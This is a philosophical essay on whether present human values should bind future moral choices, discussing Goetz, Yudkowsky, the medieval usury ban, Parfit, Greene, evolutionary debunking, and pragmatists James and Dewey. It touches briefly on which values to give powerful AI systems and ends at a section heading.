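# Should Present Human Values Bind Future Moral Choices?

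## What would it mean for today's values to bind the future?

Moral values change over time, and people a few centuries from now will probably care about some things that would seem odd or repugnant today and stop caring about some things that people now hold dear. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be a loss and whether anyone now should try to prevent it. The disagreement belongs partly to ethics, which asks how people should live, and partly to metaethics, which asks what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. Here, a value is something a person or society treats as worth pursuing or respecting for its own sake. If people want something only for what it brings about, its value is instrumental.

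One view holds that present values are a stage. They developed under a limited range of conditions and work tolerably well there, but nobody should expect them to work elsewhere or impose them on a world that has changed. Phil Goetz (2010) defends an extreme version in *Only Humans Can Have Human Values*. If a moth steers by keeping a constant angle to the moon, the same habit makes it circle a nearby lamp. Goetz thinks there is no right answer to whether the moth likes circling lamps or mistakes the lamp for the moon, and that human values are in the same position. On his account, a value is a bundle of knowledge, ways of reasoning and surroundings. Changing any part produces a different value, so trying to carry human values into a new environment "gives an error message".

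The opposing view holds that human values are the only standard for judging whether a change, including a change of values, is for better or worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gives the best-known short statement of this view in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that people replace an old rule with a better one because some higher rule of theirs favours the move, and that these higher rules exist only in human brains. If the future does not inherit human values, he expects it to be worthless rather than wonderfully strange.

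These views contradict each other less than they seem to, because one is about the range of situations in which human values can guide choices, and the other is about what "better" could mean. Someone could hold that her values are the only standard there is, and also that they can't settle questions beyond a certain range. That position would be uncomfortable, but logic alone can't rule it out.

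 The combination is at any rate consistent.

Pragmatist philosophers, above all William James and John Dewey, argued from the 1890s onward about whether moral principles are more like working hypotheses than fixed laws. The dispute returned between 2008 and 2010 on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, where people were asking what goals to give a very powerful machine. Some were content for their descendants' values to drift from theirs, as theirs had drifted from their ancestors', while others regarded any drift as a disaster. Because such a machine might pursue its original goals indefinitely, an academic question became something like a design decision.

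### Three senses of "bind"

Present values might be the *standard* by which future choices count as right or wrong, better or worse. This can hold without anyone doing anything. Someone today who says that Roman slave-owners acted wrongly is judging them by a standard they never heard of, without affecting them. Calling our values the standard for the year 3000 makes the same kind of claim about the future instead of the past.

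Earlier people's values have *authority* if later people ought to give them some weight when they choose. For example, a dead parent's wishes about the family house may have authority, but the children can take those wishes seriously and still sell the house.

*Entrenchment* is an arrangement that makes it hard or impossible for later people to act on different values, such as a constitutional clause that no majority can amend. The extreme case is *value lock-in*, in which one set of values governs for a very long time and hardly anyone can change it.

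It is easy to confuse these. In Yudkowsky's essay, an imagined opponent mistakes his defence of a standard for a defence of entrenchment, and protests against trying to "bind" the future "forever" to the prejudices of a primitive species. Yudkowsky replies that he has no objection to a civilisation of beings whose pleasures he could not begin to share, and that he expects the future to look like that if things go well.

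Someone who takes her own values as the standard might oppose entrenching them for at least two reasons. First, her values may include learning, freedom and novelty, in which case a frozen future would be bad by her own standard. *Being Against Involuntary Death and Being Open to Change Are Compatible* reports a strong version of this view from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who holds that freezing the present is itself contrary to human values because those values have always involved change between generations. Second, she may doubt that she has understood her own values correctly, in which case entrenching her present understanding could defeat what she cares about.

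Yudkowsky still takes a side on entrenchment, writing that people cannot "relax our grip on the future" and expect anything good to come of it. He wants to keep hold of human morals and what he calls "metamorals", the values people use to judge whether to change their other values. Whether this amounts to entrenchment depends on the method. Parents can pass these values on by teaching their children how to argue about right and wrong, which leaves the children free to reject the lesson. Building the values into a machine that nobody can alter would remove that freedom.

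One sense of "bind" can apply without another in other cases too. A ruler can, out of self-interest, entrench a law he knows is unjust. A person can think her grandparents' values are mistaken and still believe she should give them some weight.

### The ban on lending at interest

From at least 1150 until about 1550, the Catholic Church taught that to seek, receive or even hope for profit on a loan was the mortal sin of usury. Noonan (1993), in *Development in Moral Doctrine*, stresses that popes and three ecumenical councils proclaimed this teaching, and that theologians taught without dissent that usury broke natural law, church law and the law of the gospel. There were lawful ways to profit from credit, but they had to be carefully designed to avoid the ban. Today anyone with a savings account expects interest, and Noonan says that reciting the old doctrine invites incredulity.

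Suppose that a theologian in 1300 had asked whether his values bound the twenty-first century.

If he meant that they were the standard, he was claiming that the owner of an ordinary savings account does wrong, whatever she or her neighbours think. Whether or not he was right, the claim puts no pressure on her.

If he meant authority, he was asking her to give the old teaching some weight before opening the account. C. S. Lewis took roughly this attitude. He pointed out that the Greeks, the Jews and the medieval Christians had all forbidden lending at interest. He allowed that this might not prove modern people wrong, but he thought the agreement deserved consideration. Noonan similarly grants that rules in force deserve a presumption in their favour and that most proposed changes might well be harmful, but he adds that nobody need preserve an old rule merely to honour a past discipline.

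The medieval Church entrenched its ban on usury. The Council of Vienne (1311–1312) declared that anyone who persistently affirmed that usury was no sin should be punished as a heretic. This discouraged people from arguing for a different rule, which goes further than discouraging them from breaking the existing one. The ban still lost most of its force in the sixteenth century, as theologians re-examined particular credit contracts in the light of others they already accepted. The Church formally acknowledged the change only in the nineteenth century.

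A saver today might therefore give the theologian three separate answers: she rejects his standard, she will give his teaching a respectful hearing, and she is very glad that the Council of Vienne did not impose its view permanently.

### Did the value change, or only the beliefs?

This example appeals to people who welcome changes in values. They say our ancestors disapproved of interest because they did not know how well loans would work in a modern economy, and would change their minds if they saw modern credit. On this view, later values are better because they rest on better information.

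That argument works only if the ban on interest was a means to some other end. If people condemned interest because they thought it ruined borrowers, then evidence that it often helps borrowers gives them a reason, by their own standards, to stop condemning it. The evidence gives no such reason to people who condemned interest as wrong in itself.

In *Development or Reversal?*, a First Things review of a later book by Noonan, the theologian Avery Dulles reads the biblical ban on interest as a means of stopping the rich from exploiting the destitute. Early modern capitalists lent for a different purpose, to fund industry and commerce, and moralists gradually allowed lenders fair compensation for their time, expenses, risk and loss of the use of their money. The Church still condemns exorbitant interest, so on this reading the underlying principle never changed. The Christian Science Monitor's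 *Is charging interest sinful?* gives Dulles some support, noting that for most of Christian history people lent only to those in need.

But the medieval Church also objected to interest for a reason that did not depend on its effects. According to Jubilee Centre's *Interest in Interest*, the Church held interest to be inherently unjust, largely because the lender was charging rent for the use of money that, from the borrower's point of view, had ceased to exist as soon as he spent it. A theologian who held this view could accept that credit had produced economic growth and still consider interest unjust.

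Noonan therefore sees more than an update of beliefs. He agrees that the old rule survives if construed narrowly, since a lender still needs a just title to his profit, but in practice everyone now assumes that the title exists. The principle that a loan confers no right to profit gave way to the principle that moral judgement should focus on the lender and not on the loan. "Lend freely, hoping nothing thereby" changed from a command to an exhortation. Noonan gives several causes, including the growth of commerce and the testimony of otherwise decent Christians who worked as bankers. Anyone could observe that commerce had grown, but the decision to look at the lender instead of the loan was a change in what people thought morally relevant, which is hard to describe as discovering a fact about credit.

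The legal scholar and theologian M. Cathleen Kaveny (1999), in *A Response to John T. Noonan, Jr.*, suspects that the two sides of this argument are talking past each other because they look for change at different levels. At the level of the act, lending at interest was forbidden and became permitted. At the level of justification, "lending money at interest is always wrong" became "in precapitalist cultures, lending money is always wrong". At the level of official teaching, she considers usury the most radical of the five developments she compares, which include slavery and the persecution of heretics. Someone who regards values as provisional would expect a norm like her restated one, which held under certain conditions that nobody had thought to mention because nobody had lived outside them.

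So the popular argument is partly right. Some of the ancestors would probably have changed their minds on seeing modern credit, but others would have had to change their values first. The argument can also be made trivially true. For almost any moral change, one can find a value, such as love of one's neighbour, that is vague enough for both sides to claim, and then say that only beliefs about how to serve it have changed. Noonan considers deriving new moral doctrine from a principle that basic and doubts that logic alone would be enough. Goetz would go further and deny that beliefs and preferences can be cleanly separated.

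The people who dropped the ban on interest also needed a standard for revising moral rules, and people who agree about the ban may disagree about that standard. Noonan's standard is consistency with Christ, while the popular argument relies on what people would approve of if they were better informed. Both standards favour allowing interest, but they may not agree about the next case. For Kaveny, that case is contraception. She argues that Catholics who accept that the rule on usury depended on its circumstances, but deny this of the rule on contraception, cannot justify the difference by the kind of official pronouncement behind each rule. They will likely need to claim that sexual morality is tied to a less changeable part of human nature than justice in lending is.

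### Truth, and whose values "ours" are

Moral realists and anti-realists disagree about what it means to say that the medieval ban on charging interest was wrong, rather than merely different from what people think now. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, there may be a fact about whether interest is unjust, which medieval theologians and modern bankers are both trying to get right. Present values are then at best a good guide to what is morally true. Moral anti-realism is the view that no moral claim is true independently of what some person or group values. An anti-realist can still call the ban a mistake, but only by her own values, or by the theologians' values once their factual errors are corrected.

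A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pressed this point in a comment, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, by asking whether human morality is in some deep sense better than that of the Kzinti, a fictional alien species whose ideal world includes rigid hierarchies and duels to the death. Another reader answered that it is better "in the sense that it is ours". Many anti-realists will think this is the only honest answer, though realists will find it hopeless.

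Neither realism nor anti-realism settles whether to entrench any values. The bishops at Vienne believed they were protecting a moral truth, which made them more willing to punish dissent. A realist who worried more about being wrong could instead keep every question open. An anti-realist can want to entrench her values because she cares about them, or refuse to because she also cares about letting other people choose.

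The phrase "our values" is also ambiguous. It could mean the values of everyone now alive, or only the values that all human societies share. In practice it often means the values of educated people in rich Western countries, who write most of the essays on the subject.

The choice of whose values to count matters even for lending. "Our ancestors condemned interest" is true of the medieval Church but much less true of ancient Greece, where, according to *Usury in Greek, Roman and Rabbinic Thought*, people generally accepted interest as legitimate, though some of the greatest philosophers opposed it. This also suggests that civilisations agreed less than Lewis supposed. "We accept interest" is too general as well, since Islam has a similar prohibition, which Noonan described in 1993 as still governing Muslim countries. Goetz makes a similar point about values that his readers would think far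 more basic. He says that the idea that violence, sexism, racism and slavery are bad has been a minority opinion across human history.

The values that all societies share may be more stable, but there are fewer of them. Gratitude to someone who has saved your life and the wish that humanity should not die out may be among them. Yudkowsky's examples are of this general kind. He worries about a future that repeats one experience forever, or that contains no conscious beings to enjoy it. People who reply that values have always changed without catastrophe are usually thinking of values about things like usury, honour or the position of women. Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different values. But anyone who wants "our values" to govern the future has to say which ones they mean, and the shared ones don't settle questions such as whether a banker may charge five per cent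 interest.

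## Are our values reliable only in the conditions that formed them?

People who regard present values as provisional suspect that most moral rules have hidden conditions, as Kaveny thinks the rule on usury did. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Evolution, culture and personal learning shaped human values under particular conditions.
2. This history gives people grounds for trusting a value only where conditions are similar.
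3. Many future choices will arise under very different conditions.
4. Therefore people should not apply their present values to those choices.

Hardly anyone disputes that values have a history of this sort. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, researchers have moved towards a hybrid account in which culture greatly modifies a shared biological core. Evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides et al. emphasise that the mind's systems evolved to solve our ancestors' problems of survival and reproduction.

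People dispute how tightly conditions determine values. Goetz takes an extreme position in a companion post, *Value evolution*, claiming that societies adopt moral advances when those in power stand to profit. The northern American states turned against slavery, he says, partly because their short growing season made it cheaper to hire workers for the busy months. Commenters sharply criticized this history, arguing that most of the tropical colonies in the New World abolished slavery well before the United States did, and that northern factories could have used slaves all year round. If they are right, moral views can change well before economic conditions favor the change, and a change in conditions is weaker evidence that a value has stopped working than Goetz supposes.

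The argument depends mostly on the inference from where values formed to where anyone can trust them. Its defenders reason that a habit which worked in one setting did so because of features of that setting, and is untested elsewhere. A statistician has a similar reason not to extend a fitted curve far beyond the data. But "worked" is vague. A habit can work by keeping people alive, making them happy, or leading them to do what is right, and the argument looks quite different depending on which of these its defenders mean.

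### Goetz on moths, snakes and sugar

Goetz doubts that there is any fact about what a value requires once conditions have changed. He considers two ways of finding one. You could look at what a creature itself seeks and enjoys, which he calls its organismal preference, or at the outcome that made the trait useful to its ancestors, which he calls the evolutionary preference. The moth at the lamp keeps the constant angle it seeks, but it no longer flies anywhere, and flying somewhere was the use of the angle. (The biology is controversial, as Goetz admits.)

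He then applies both tests to people. Humans enjoy sex because it led to children among their ancestors. A couple using contraception gets the enjoyment without the children, and most people see no mistake in that, though Goetz notes that Catholics do. So in this case most people judge by the organismal preference.

Humans also like sugar, fat and salt because ancestors who liked them ate better. If the couple is making no mistake, it seems that someone who lives on doughnuts isn't making one either, and that her craving is a true human value that needs no correction.

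In Goetz's snake example, the shape and movement of snakes frighten people, and this fear protected their ancestors from the poisonous ones. The world is now full of friendly cybernetic snakes. Goetz draws the conclusion "Death to the friendly snakes!" because anyone who sticks with the organismal preference has to regard the fear as a human value worth preserving.

Most readers want to excuse the couple, correct the doughnut-eater and spare the snakes. Goetz argues that these reactions come from the other values educated Westerners currently hold, not from a consistent rule. A Homeric Greek, who admired skill at violence above almost everything, would have judged some of the cases differently. Goetz pictures a person's values as a network that can settle into any of several stable states, such as a Catholic, a Nazi or a tolerant cosmopolitan one. The right answers seem obvious to a person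 in any of these states.

This is why Goetz counts knowledge, reasoning and surroundings as parts of the value itself. He tells an allegedly true story about a psychology professor who liked to pace while lecturing. His students agreed to look interested when he moved left and bored when he moved right. By the end of the semester he gave the whole lecture from the front left corner, without realizing that his habits had changed. If the professor still stands there for next year's class, Goetz thinks there is no right answer to whether he values attentive students or the corner. Someone who copied the professor's stated preferences into a new mind, with better logic and a different audience, could not claim to have copied his values.

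One reader of the post accepted that people truly value the taste of sugar, because they also value their health, which can outweigh it. Goetz replied that the whole network of values does the outweighing, not any single value, and that a different network would produce a different balance.

That seems correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he started with. It implies that people with different values would extend a taste or a fear in different ways, but not that a particular person can't extend hers. A woman who is terrified of snakes can learn that the new ones are harmless, consider what else she cares about, and decide to get over her fear, even if others might decide differently.

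Near the end of the post, Goetz retreats to the milder claim that the number of value systems consistent with what we know of human values grows as a creature and its surroundings differ more from the human case. That is much easier to believe than the claim that any change of surroundings produces an error message.

### Parfit on small communities

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) also argues that ordinary morality suits certain conditions, but he doesn't appeal to evolution. Until the twentieth century, he says, most people lived in small communities, where one person's acts could affect only a few others. Anyone who did great harm had to harm particular people, who would notice and resent it. People could therefore plausibly assume that if nobody had grounds for complaint, nobody had done any harm. The assumption fails now that each of us can have tiny effects on millions of people.

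Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with his own victim. In the Bad Old Days, each torturer turned the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but by the end of the day the victim was in severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. If unnoticeable effects can't make an act wrong, then none of the torturers has acted wrongly, which Parfit considers absurd.

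Parfit's example is commuting. A person who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand others by two seconds each. Nobody would complain about two seconds, but together they lose over half an hour, and if most people choose to drive, they all sit in traffic for a long time every day. He thinks we should ask both whether an act will harm other people and whether it belongs to a set of acts that together harm them.

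He keeps one value fixed, which is concern for what happens to other people. He gives up a belief about which acts can hurt them, because the concern still applies in a city of millions. So he accepts that an old moral rule had a limited range, but he shows this by applying a present value outside the conditions in which people acquired it. If the limited-conditions argument ruled that out, he could not have made his case against the torturers.

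In a review of Parfit's book, Adams (1989) rejects both Parfit's case for a more impersonal ethics and his claim that common-sense morality fails on its own terms. If Adams is right, Parfit is partly judging common-sense morality by a rival standard rather than its own.

Parfit's method also leaves some disagreements unresolved. Suppose that only one torturer turns up for work, on a day when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses his button once, knowing that nobody will notice the difference and that no one else is adding to the pain. Parfit is inclined to think that he acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree, and he grants that their view is not implausible. These people can share Parfit's concern for suffering and agree with him about the thousand torturers, yet disagree about the single torturer. This is the kind of disagreement that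 Goetz's milder claim would lead you to expect.

### Greene on unfamiliar problems

The neuroscientist Joshua Greene brings experimental psychology into the argument in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2015), which first appeared in the journal *Ethics* in 2014. In his 2013 talk of the same name, he compares quick emotional reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and conscious reasoning to its manual mode, which is slow but can handle anything.

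*Cognitive Miracles*, a set of teaching notes on the article, quotes Greene's central claim that it would take a "cognitive miracle" for people to have reliably good moral instincts about problems that neither genes, culture nor personal experience has prepared them for. As far as anyone knows, quick reactions can get the information they need only from these three sources. Greene concludes that people facing such unfamiliar problems should rely less on automatic reactions and more on conscious reasoning. The Carnegie Council (2013), which hosted him for a talk, summarised his practical advice as thinking fast about problems within small groups and slowly about problems between large ones. This boundary is very near the one Parfit drew.

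Greene also argues that some automatic reactions respond to the wrong things. His evidence includes a 2009 experiment on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a man called Joe sacrifices one person on a footbridge. The Psychologist reports that students judged four versions of the story, in which Joe pushed the victim with his hands, pushed him with a pole, or dropped him through a trapdoor using either a nearby switch or one further away.

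The location of the switch made no difference to the students' judgements. They rated pushing with the pole as badly as pushing with the hands, so bodily contact made no difference either. But they judged pushing with the pole to be worse than using the switch. The experimenters concluded that people object to "personal force", meaning force that comes from the agent's own muscles. In a second experiment, the students condemned an act most when Joe used personal force and intended the harm.

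Greene (2016) regards such findings as an approximate description of why people react to trolley problems as they do. He also draws a moral conclusion, which Dale and Gawronski's *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* summarises as the claim that personal force is morally irrelevant, so the judgements it influences are at least somewhat unreliable. These are mostly deontological judgements, which hold that certain acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best result. Greene would have people put more trust in consequentialist judgements, which are based only on results, when they face unfamiliar problems.

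The experiment alone can't establish his conclusion. It is evidence that the use of muscular force affects students' moral judgements, and he also needs the claim that it shouldn't. That claim is plausible, but it is a moral judgement, and anyone who makes it relies on present values. Someone could object that a man willing to push a stranger to his death with his own hands has shown us something about his character.

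The psychology is also in dispute. Other experiments have mostly found that people still object to using one person to save others when nobody applies personal force, so that force explains only part of the reaction. Dale and Gawronski report that many cognitive scientists reject, on empirical grounds, Greene's division of moral judgement into two processes. If the mind doesn't divide that way, telling people to switch to manual mode isn't very helpful.

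The worst difficulty here is deciding which problems are unfamiliar, and Dale centres his critique on it in *Neurons and normativity*. Greene counts a problem as unfamiliar if people lack *adequate* evolutionary, cultural or personal experience of it. Pushing a man off a bridge is violence, which humans have always known, but doing so to save five strangers from a trolley is new. To tell whether the old experience is adequate for the new case, you would need a way to check whether the reaction is correct, and if you had that you would hardly need the principle.

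Greene argues that when two people know the relevant facts and still disagree about what to do, their intuitions probably conflict, so at least one person's must be wrong. Since neither can tell whose, both should be suspicious of their own. This is good advice, but it only helps when people disagree. The medieval theologians were unanimous about usury, so it would have given them no reason to doubt their intuitions.

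The philosopher Peter Railton is more optimistic about intuition. As Greene (2017) describes his view, intuition can be sophisticated and flexible because it draws on a lifetime of experience. Railton's example is a defence attorney whose sense of how a murder trial is going helps her to win it. If he is right, people can trust their moral reactions in a wider range of situations as they learn, and someone with years of courtroom experience can trust hers in a setting her ancestors never encountered. But jury verdicts have also shown the attorney, over many years, whether she was right. We will get no such feedback on choices that will mostly affect people living five hundred years from now. This lack of feedback is a better reason for caution about the far future than its unfamiliarity alone.

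### Bounded Morality

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why a moral rule might suit some conditions and not others. It models a moral situation as a network in which each point is a being that matters morally and each link is a way the treatment of one being directly affects another. The *breadth* of a person's picture of the situation is the total number of points and links it includes. Its *depth* is the number of steps ahead that she follows the consequences.

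An ideal reasoner would represent everyone and look ahead forever. She would score a course of action by adding up welfare at every step, with later steps counting for less:

M = U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + …

Here U is the total welfare at each step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Real people lump others into groups and stop counting after a while. *Moral regret* is the expected loss from doing so.

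Suppose that ten households live in a village and each directly affects all the others. A complete picture has 10 points and 90 links, which gives it a breadth of 100. In a town of 1,000 such households, the breadth is 1,000,000, so a hundred times as many households produce ten thousand times the breadth. For depth, suppose that a practice does the same amount of harm every year and γ is 0.99. Someone who considers only the first eleven years will see about a tenth of the total. A rule that ignores later consequences might therefore work well against theft, where the victim soon notices, and very badly against a poison that builds up slowly in a river.

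Kanwal and colleagues infer that ethical theories are best understood as locally efficient strategies for different levels of demand, not as competing accounts of moral truth. This makes the limited-conditions argument more precise, since a strategy that incurs little regret in a village may incur a great deal in a town. But the model assumes a fixed moral objective, which limits what the argument can prove. They define progress as doing better at that objective with the same resources, and explicitly not as getting closer to a uniquely correct morality. The model therefore can't be used to judge whether the *objective* will still be suitable in the year 3000.

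### Errors need a standard

Parfit, Greene, and Kanwal and colleagues all criticise old moral habits by a standard they hold constant, whether it is concern for others, a judgement about what is morally relevant, or a measure of welfare. They need one because nothing is an error except by some standard. The moth succeeds at keeping a constant angle to a bright light, so its flight is a mistake only by some other standard, such as whether it gets somewhere.

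Goetz sees this more clearly than most people who use his argument, which is why he refuses to say whether the moth is wrong. But his refusal makes it hard to reach the conclusion that people should not apply their values to a changed world. If there is no fact about what someone's values require there, then she violates nothing by extending them in whatever way seems natural to her. To tell her that she *should* hold back, you need a value that does still apply, such as modesty, or fairness to the people who will live with the results. (Whether a standard could come from anywhere other than people's own values is a separate dispute.)

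Goetz presents a dilemma. If some values hold independently of human beings, people should use those and ignore the human ones. If none do, human values have no unambiguous meaning outside a human context, and the only consistent way to carry them on is to produce more humans. But by his own definition even that wouldn't work, because humans in the year 3000 will know different things and live in different surroundings.

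The same definition also causes trouble for our present values. The doughnuts, the condoms and the lamp already exist, and people now use inherited values in cities, with antibiotics and pensions. If new surroundings make a value void, ours became void some time ago. When an argument would void so many of our values, it is usually more reasonable to doubt the argument than the values.

Goetz accepts part of this, and thinks today's ethical disagreements largely result from people extending ancestral values into an artificial environment. No doubt some do, but people also agree about plenty of new things. Few had to think hard about whether emptying a stranger's bank account by computer was theft. And people disagreed, even with themselves, long before the modern world. Goetz's own example is Hector in the *Iliad*, torn between saving his family and saving his honour in a society that had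 changed very little since his father's time.

There is also the old objection that a belief's origin does not settle whether it is true. Dale and Saad (2024) discuss this in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, using an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone once gave you a pill that makes people believe this. Your belief might still be true by coincidence, but the discovery removes your reason for holding it.

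Learning that a value comes from vanished conditions is usually less damaging than learning about the pill, because a value can outlast those conditions for good reason. People presumably fear heights because their ancestors fell out of trees and off cliffs. The fear is still sound in a skyscraper, because a long drop still kills. A change in conditions undermines a response only if it removes the feature that made the response a good one. Cheap food has undermined the craving for sugar in this way, and large populations have undermined the rule that harm requires a victim with a complaint. On Dulles's reading, commercial credit did the same to the ban on interest, because the borrowers were no longer destitute.

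This suggests that the limited-conditions argument has to be made separately for each value. It works best on rules that serve some further purpose, because we can use the purpose to work out which past conditions the rule depended on. It is much harder to name a past condition that made it right to care about other people's suffering and that the future might lack. Concern for others may have spread because it benefited small groups whose members needed each other, but people who care about suffering never thought that its wrongness depended on such benefits.

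### Evolutionary debunking

Debunkers think that this kind of explanation does more damage than I have allowed so far.

The philosopher Sharon Street gave the best-known version of this argument in 2006. As Dale and Saad summarise it, natural selection shaped our values to a significant extent, and there is no reason to believe that knowing moral truths would have helped anyone leave more descendants, so our values are extremely unlikely to match those truths.

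Street's argument is more radical than the limited-conditions argument, and the two are hard to combine. Someone who holds that values are reliable *only* in the conditions that formed them accepts that they are reliable there. A moral realist who accepts Street's premises has no basis for this. Selection favoured whatever helped people to survive and reproduce, and even in the conditions that formed it, a value that did this could still be morally mistaken. Before such a realist can claim that her values are reliable only in those conditions, she needs some reason to think they were reliable there at all.

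She can draw on Dale and Saad, who think that arguments against all moral values at once are arguably the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to overhaul so many beliefs. Local debunking arguments target only some values, such as retribution, egoism or the preference for one's own species, so we can still use our other values to judge the ones in question. Dale and Saad count Greene's argument against deontological judgements as local.

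The realist can also ask how large the error is likely to be. Acting on moral beliefs that are seriously wrong about something immensely important would be a disaster. Acting on beliefs that only use somewhat parochial categories, which roughly approximate the truth, may be tolerable. Street's argument raises the possibility of the first sort of error, but a realist who trusts careful moral reflection will expect the second.

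Street herself responded by giving up realism for constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual attitudes. If humans had evolved differently, their attitudes would have been different, and so would the moral facts. Dale and Saad compare morality on this view to etiquette. Nobody worries that evolution has misled us about table manners, because our attitudes determine what good manners are.

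But they doubt that this protects anti-realists from debunking. Constructivism is itself a claim about what morality is, and its supporters usually take that claim to be true whatever anyone thinks. A debunker can therefore ask whether evolution misled them about it. Some anti-realists also want to preserve the ordinary idea that whole societies can be mistaken and can improve. The more of that idea they preserve, the more they need to give the debunker the same explanation that realists do.

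Local arguments can also apply to constructivists. Dale and Saad imagine a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose she also holds that the moral facts are whatever would survive full information and reflection. If certain facts about evolution mean that her belief about food would not survive, then learning those facts gives her evidence, by her own theory, that the belief is false.

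Their paper is about which values people should give to artificial intelligence, and in it they worry about debunking that goes too far. A system might learn, correctly in their view, to discard prejudice against other species because it grew out of tribal loyalty. It might then stop valuing friends and family for the same reason. People can make this mistake too. The shared origin gives them a reason to examine both attitudes, but they can keep one and drop the other only by considering what else supports each.

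## Can a value be provisional and still guide action?

Anyone who reviews her values one at a time has to keep living by them in the meantime. The pragmatists thought everyone is always in this position and saw nothing wrong with it. They regarded a value as a stage in an inquiry. People act on it, see what happens, and then keep or change it.

### James on why nobody can finish ethics in advance

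William James writes in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891) that ethics, like physics, cannot reach a final truth "until the last man has had his experience and said his say".

James's reason depends on his view of obligation. He thinks nothing would be good or bad in a universe that contained only rocks. When a creature wants something, it makes a claim, and in his view every claim creates some obligation to satisfy it. Only a competing claim can give anyone a reason to refuse. He regards a moral order that exists apart from all claims as a superstition, or at best a convenient abstraction. This makes him an anti-realist, although he still thinks someone who ignores other people's claims does wrong.

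James argues that, since claims conflict, the best act is the one that satisfies as many as possible and destroys the fewest other ideals. To work this out in advance, a philosopher would have to know how each social arrangement would turn out and what everyone will ever want, even though people keep inventing new ideals. James's examples of experiments then under way include socialism, free trade, prohibition and the campaign against vivisection. He would judge each by whether complaints grew or died down once people had tried it, and he expects "the cries of the wounded" to soon alert a philosopher who makes a bad mistake.

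James is therefore appalled by the thought of a single moralist with the power to decide which goods survive. He would prefer permanent chaos, even if the moralist were the most enlightened person alive. He rejects entrenchment this firmly while denying that there is any standard beyond what living creatures (or a God, if there is one) demand.

James does, however, allow one unconditional commandment, to seek the largest total of good that one can see, and he never suggests that experience might overturn it. One of his examples seems to count against it. He imagines a world in which millions of people are permanently happy on condition that one lost soul, far away, lives in lonely torture. James expects his readers to find this bargain hideous, yet millions of demands seem to outweigh one. Either the commandment or the reaction needs revising, and he doesn't say which.

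### Dewey on principles as hypotheses

John Dewey, in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), applies the comparison with science to moral rules. He thinks that a principle sums up how earlier judgements worked out in practice, and that people should use it to investigate a new case rather than expect it to decide the case. He remarks that in medicine, someone who offers ready-made cures for everything is called a quack. He also leaves more open than James does. *Ethics reconstructed* begins with a passage in which Dewey denies that moral situations can be reduced to a single principle, which would rule out James's commandment too.

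The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes how to test a value judgement. People need one when their habits fail them. They act on it, then ask whether it solved the problem with acceptable side effects, whether it helps with new problems, and whether living by a different judgement would turn out better.

Suppose a hospital has always hidden terminal diagnoses from patients to spare them distress. Some patients guess the truth anyway, stop believing their doctors, and die without making a will. Dewey would have the staff take note of this, try telling the patients who ask, and observe the results. They don't need to settle the ethics of truth-telling first, and they can keep treating patients throughout.

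A rule like this one, which serves a purpose, is easier to test than a value that people hold for its own sake. Nobody can check whether honesty "works" without saying what it is supposed to achieve. But people can practice honesty alongside the other things they care about, and find out whether they still want to live by it.

One objection is that judging the results requires a fixed measure, just as a carpenter needs a ruler. Dewey replies that heat and moisture can change a ruler too, and that people developed rulers by comparing particular things. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a standard must be eternal to be useful. But the hospital staff still need a standard, since the results count against the old rule only because they already care about trust and about patients putting their affairs in order.

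### Two kinds of milestone

Calling today's values a milestone could mean either of two things, which a comparison with physics helps to distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* notes that philosophers debating scientific change often use the replacement of Newton's mechanics as an example.

For an object of mass m moving at speed v, Newton's mechanics gives a kinetic energy of ½mv². Relativity gives (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 1% of the speed of light, about 3,000 kilometres a second, the two answers differ by about 0.0075%. At 10% they differ by about 0.75%, and at half the speed of light the relativistic figure is about 24% higher. At 90% it is roughly 3.2 times Newton's. So an engineer who designs a bridge with Newton's formula makes no error that matters. The two formulas become almost identical at low speeds,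 so relativity also explains why Newton's worked so well.

Some moral changes seem to limit where an old rule applies without rejecting it entirely. On Dulles's reading, the ban on interest still gives roughly the right answer when a rich man lends to a starving neighbour, but not when the borrower is a shipping company. Someone who now accepts commercial interest needn't think that the rule was bad in the village where people first followed it. Defenders of the limited-conditions argument tend to think of present values in the same way.

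The rejection of slavery is different, because it is hard to say what conditions would correspond to the "low speeds". Even if ancient armies would otherwise have killed their captives, that shows only that slavery was better than a massacre. A captive presumably still wanted to go home, and on James's theory her wish made a claim on her owner, in the first century as much as in the nineteenth. His moral reckoning was badly wrong from the start, because it left out most of what mattered to her.

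In *Progressive Valuation*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher also holds that a practice like slavery was already a problem when the people in charge saw nothing wrong with it. He is still reluctant to judge people who sincerely followed the morality they had learned as harshly as people who flouted it. Similarly, he points out that many of Galileo's opponents argued quite reasonably by the accepted methods of their day.

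Even so, scientific and moral changes have different consequences. Revising Newton's formula didn't mean that anyone owed its users an apology. But if slavery was wrong at the time, slave owners owed something to the people they enslaved, and perhaps the owners' institutions still do.

A single moral change can also include both kinds. Many slave-owners prized their own liberty, and they were right that nobody should hold them in bondage. Abolitionists extended that value to more people. But they rejected the belief that some people are fit to be property, rather than finding a range of cases in which it was approximately true. Asking whether "the old values" were milestones is therefore too crude, since people might keep one as a special case and be ashamed of another.

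### Firm but not final

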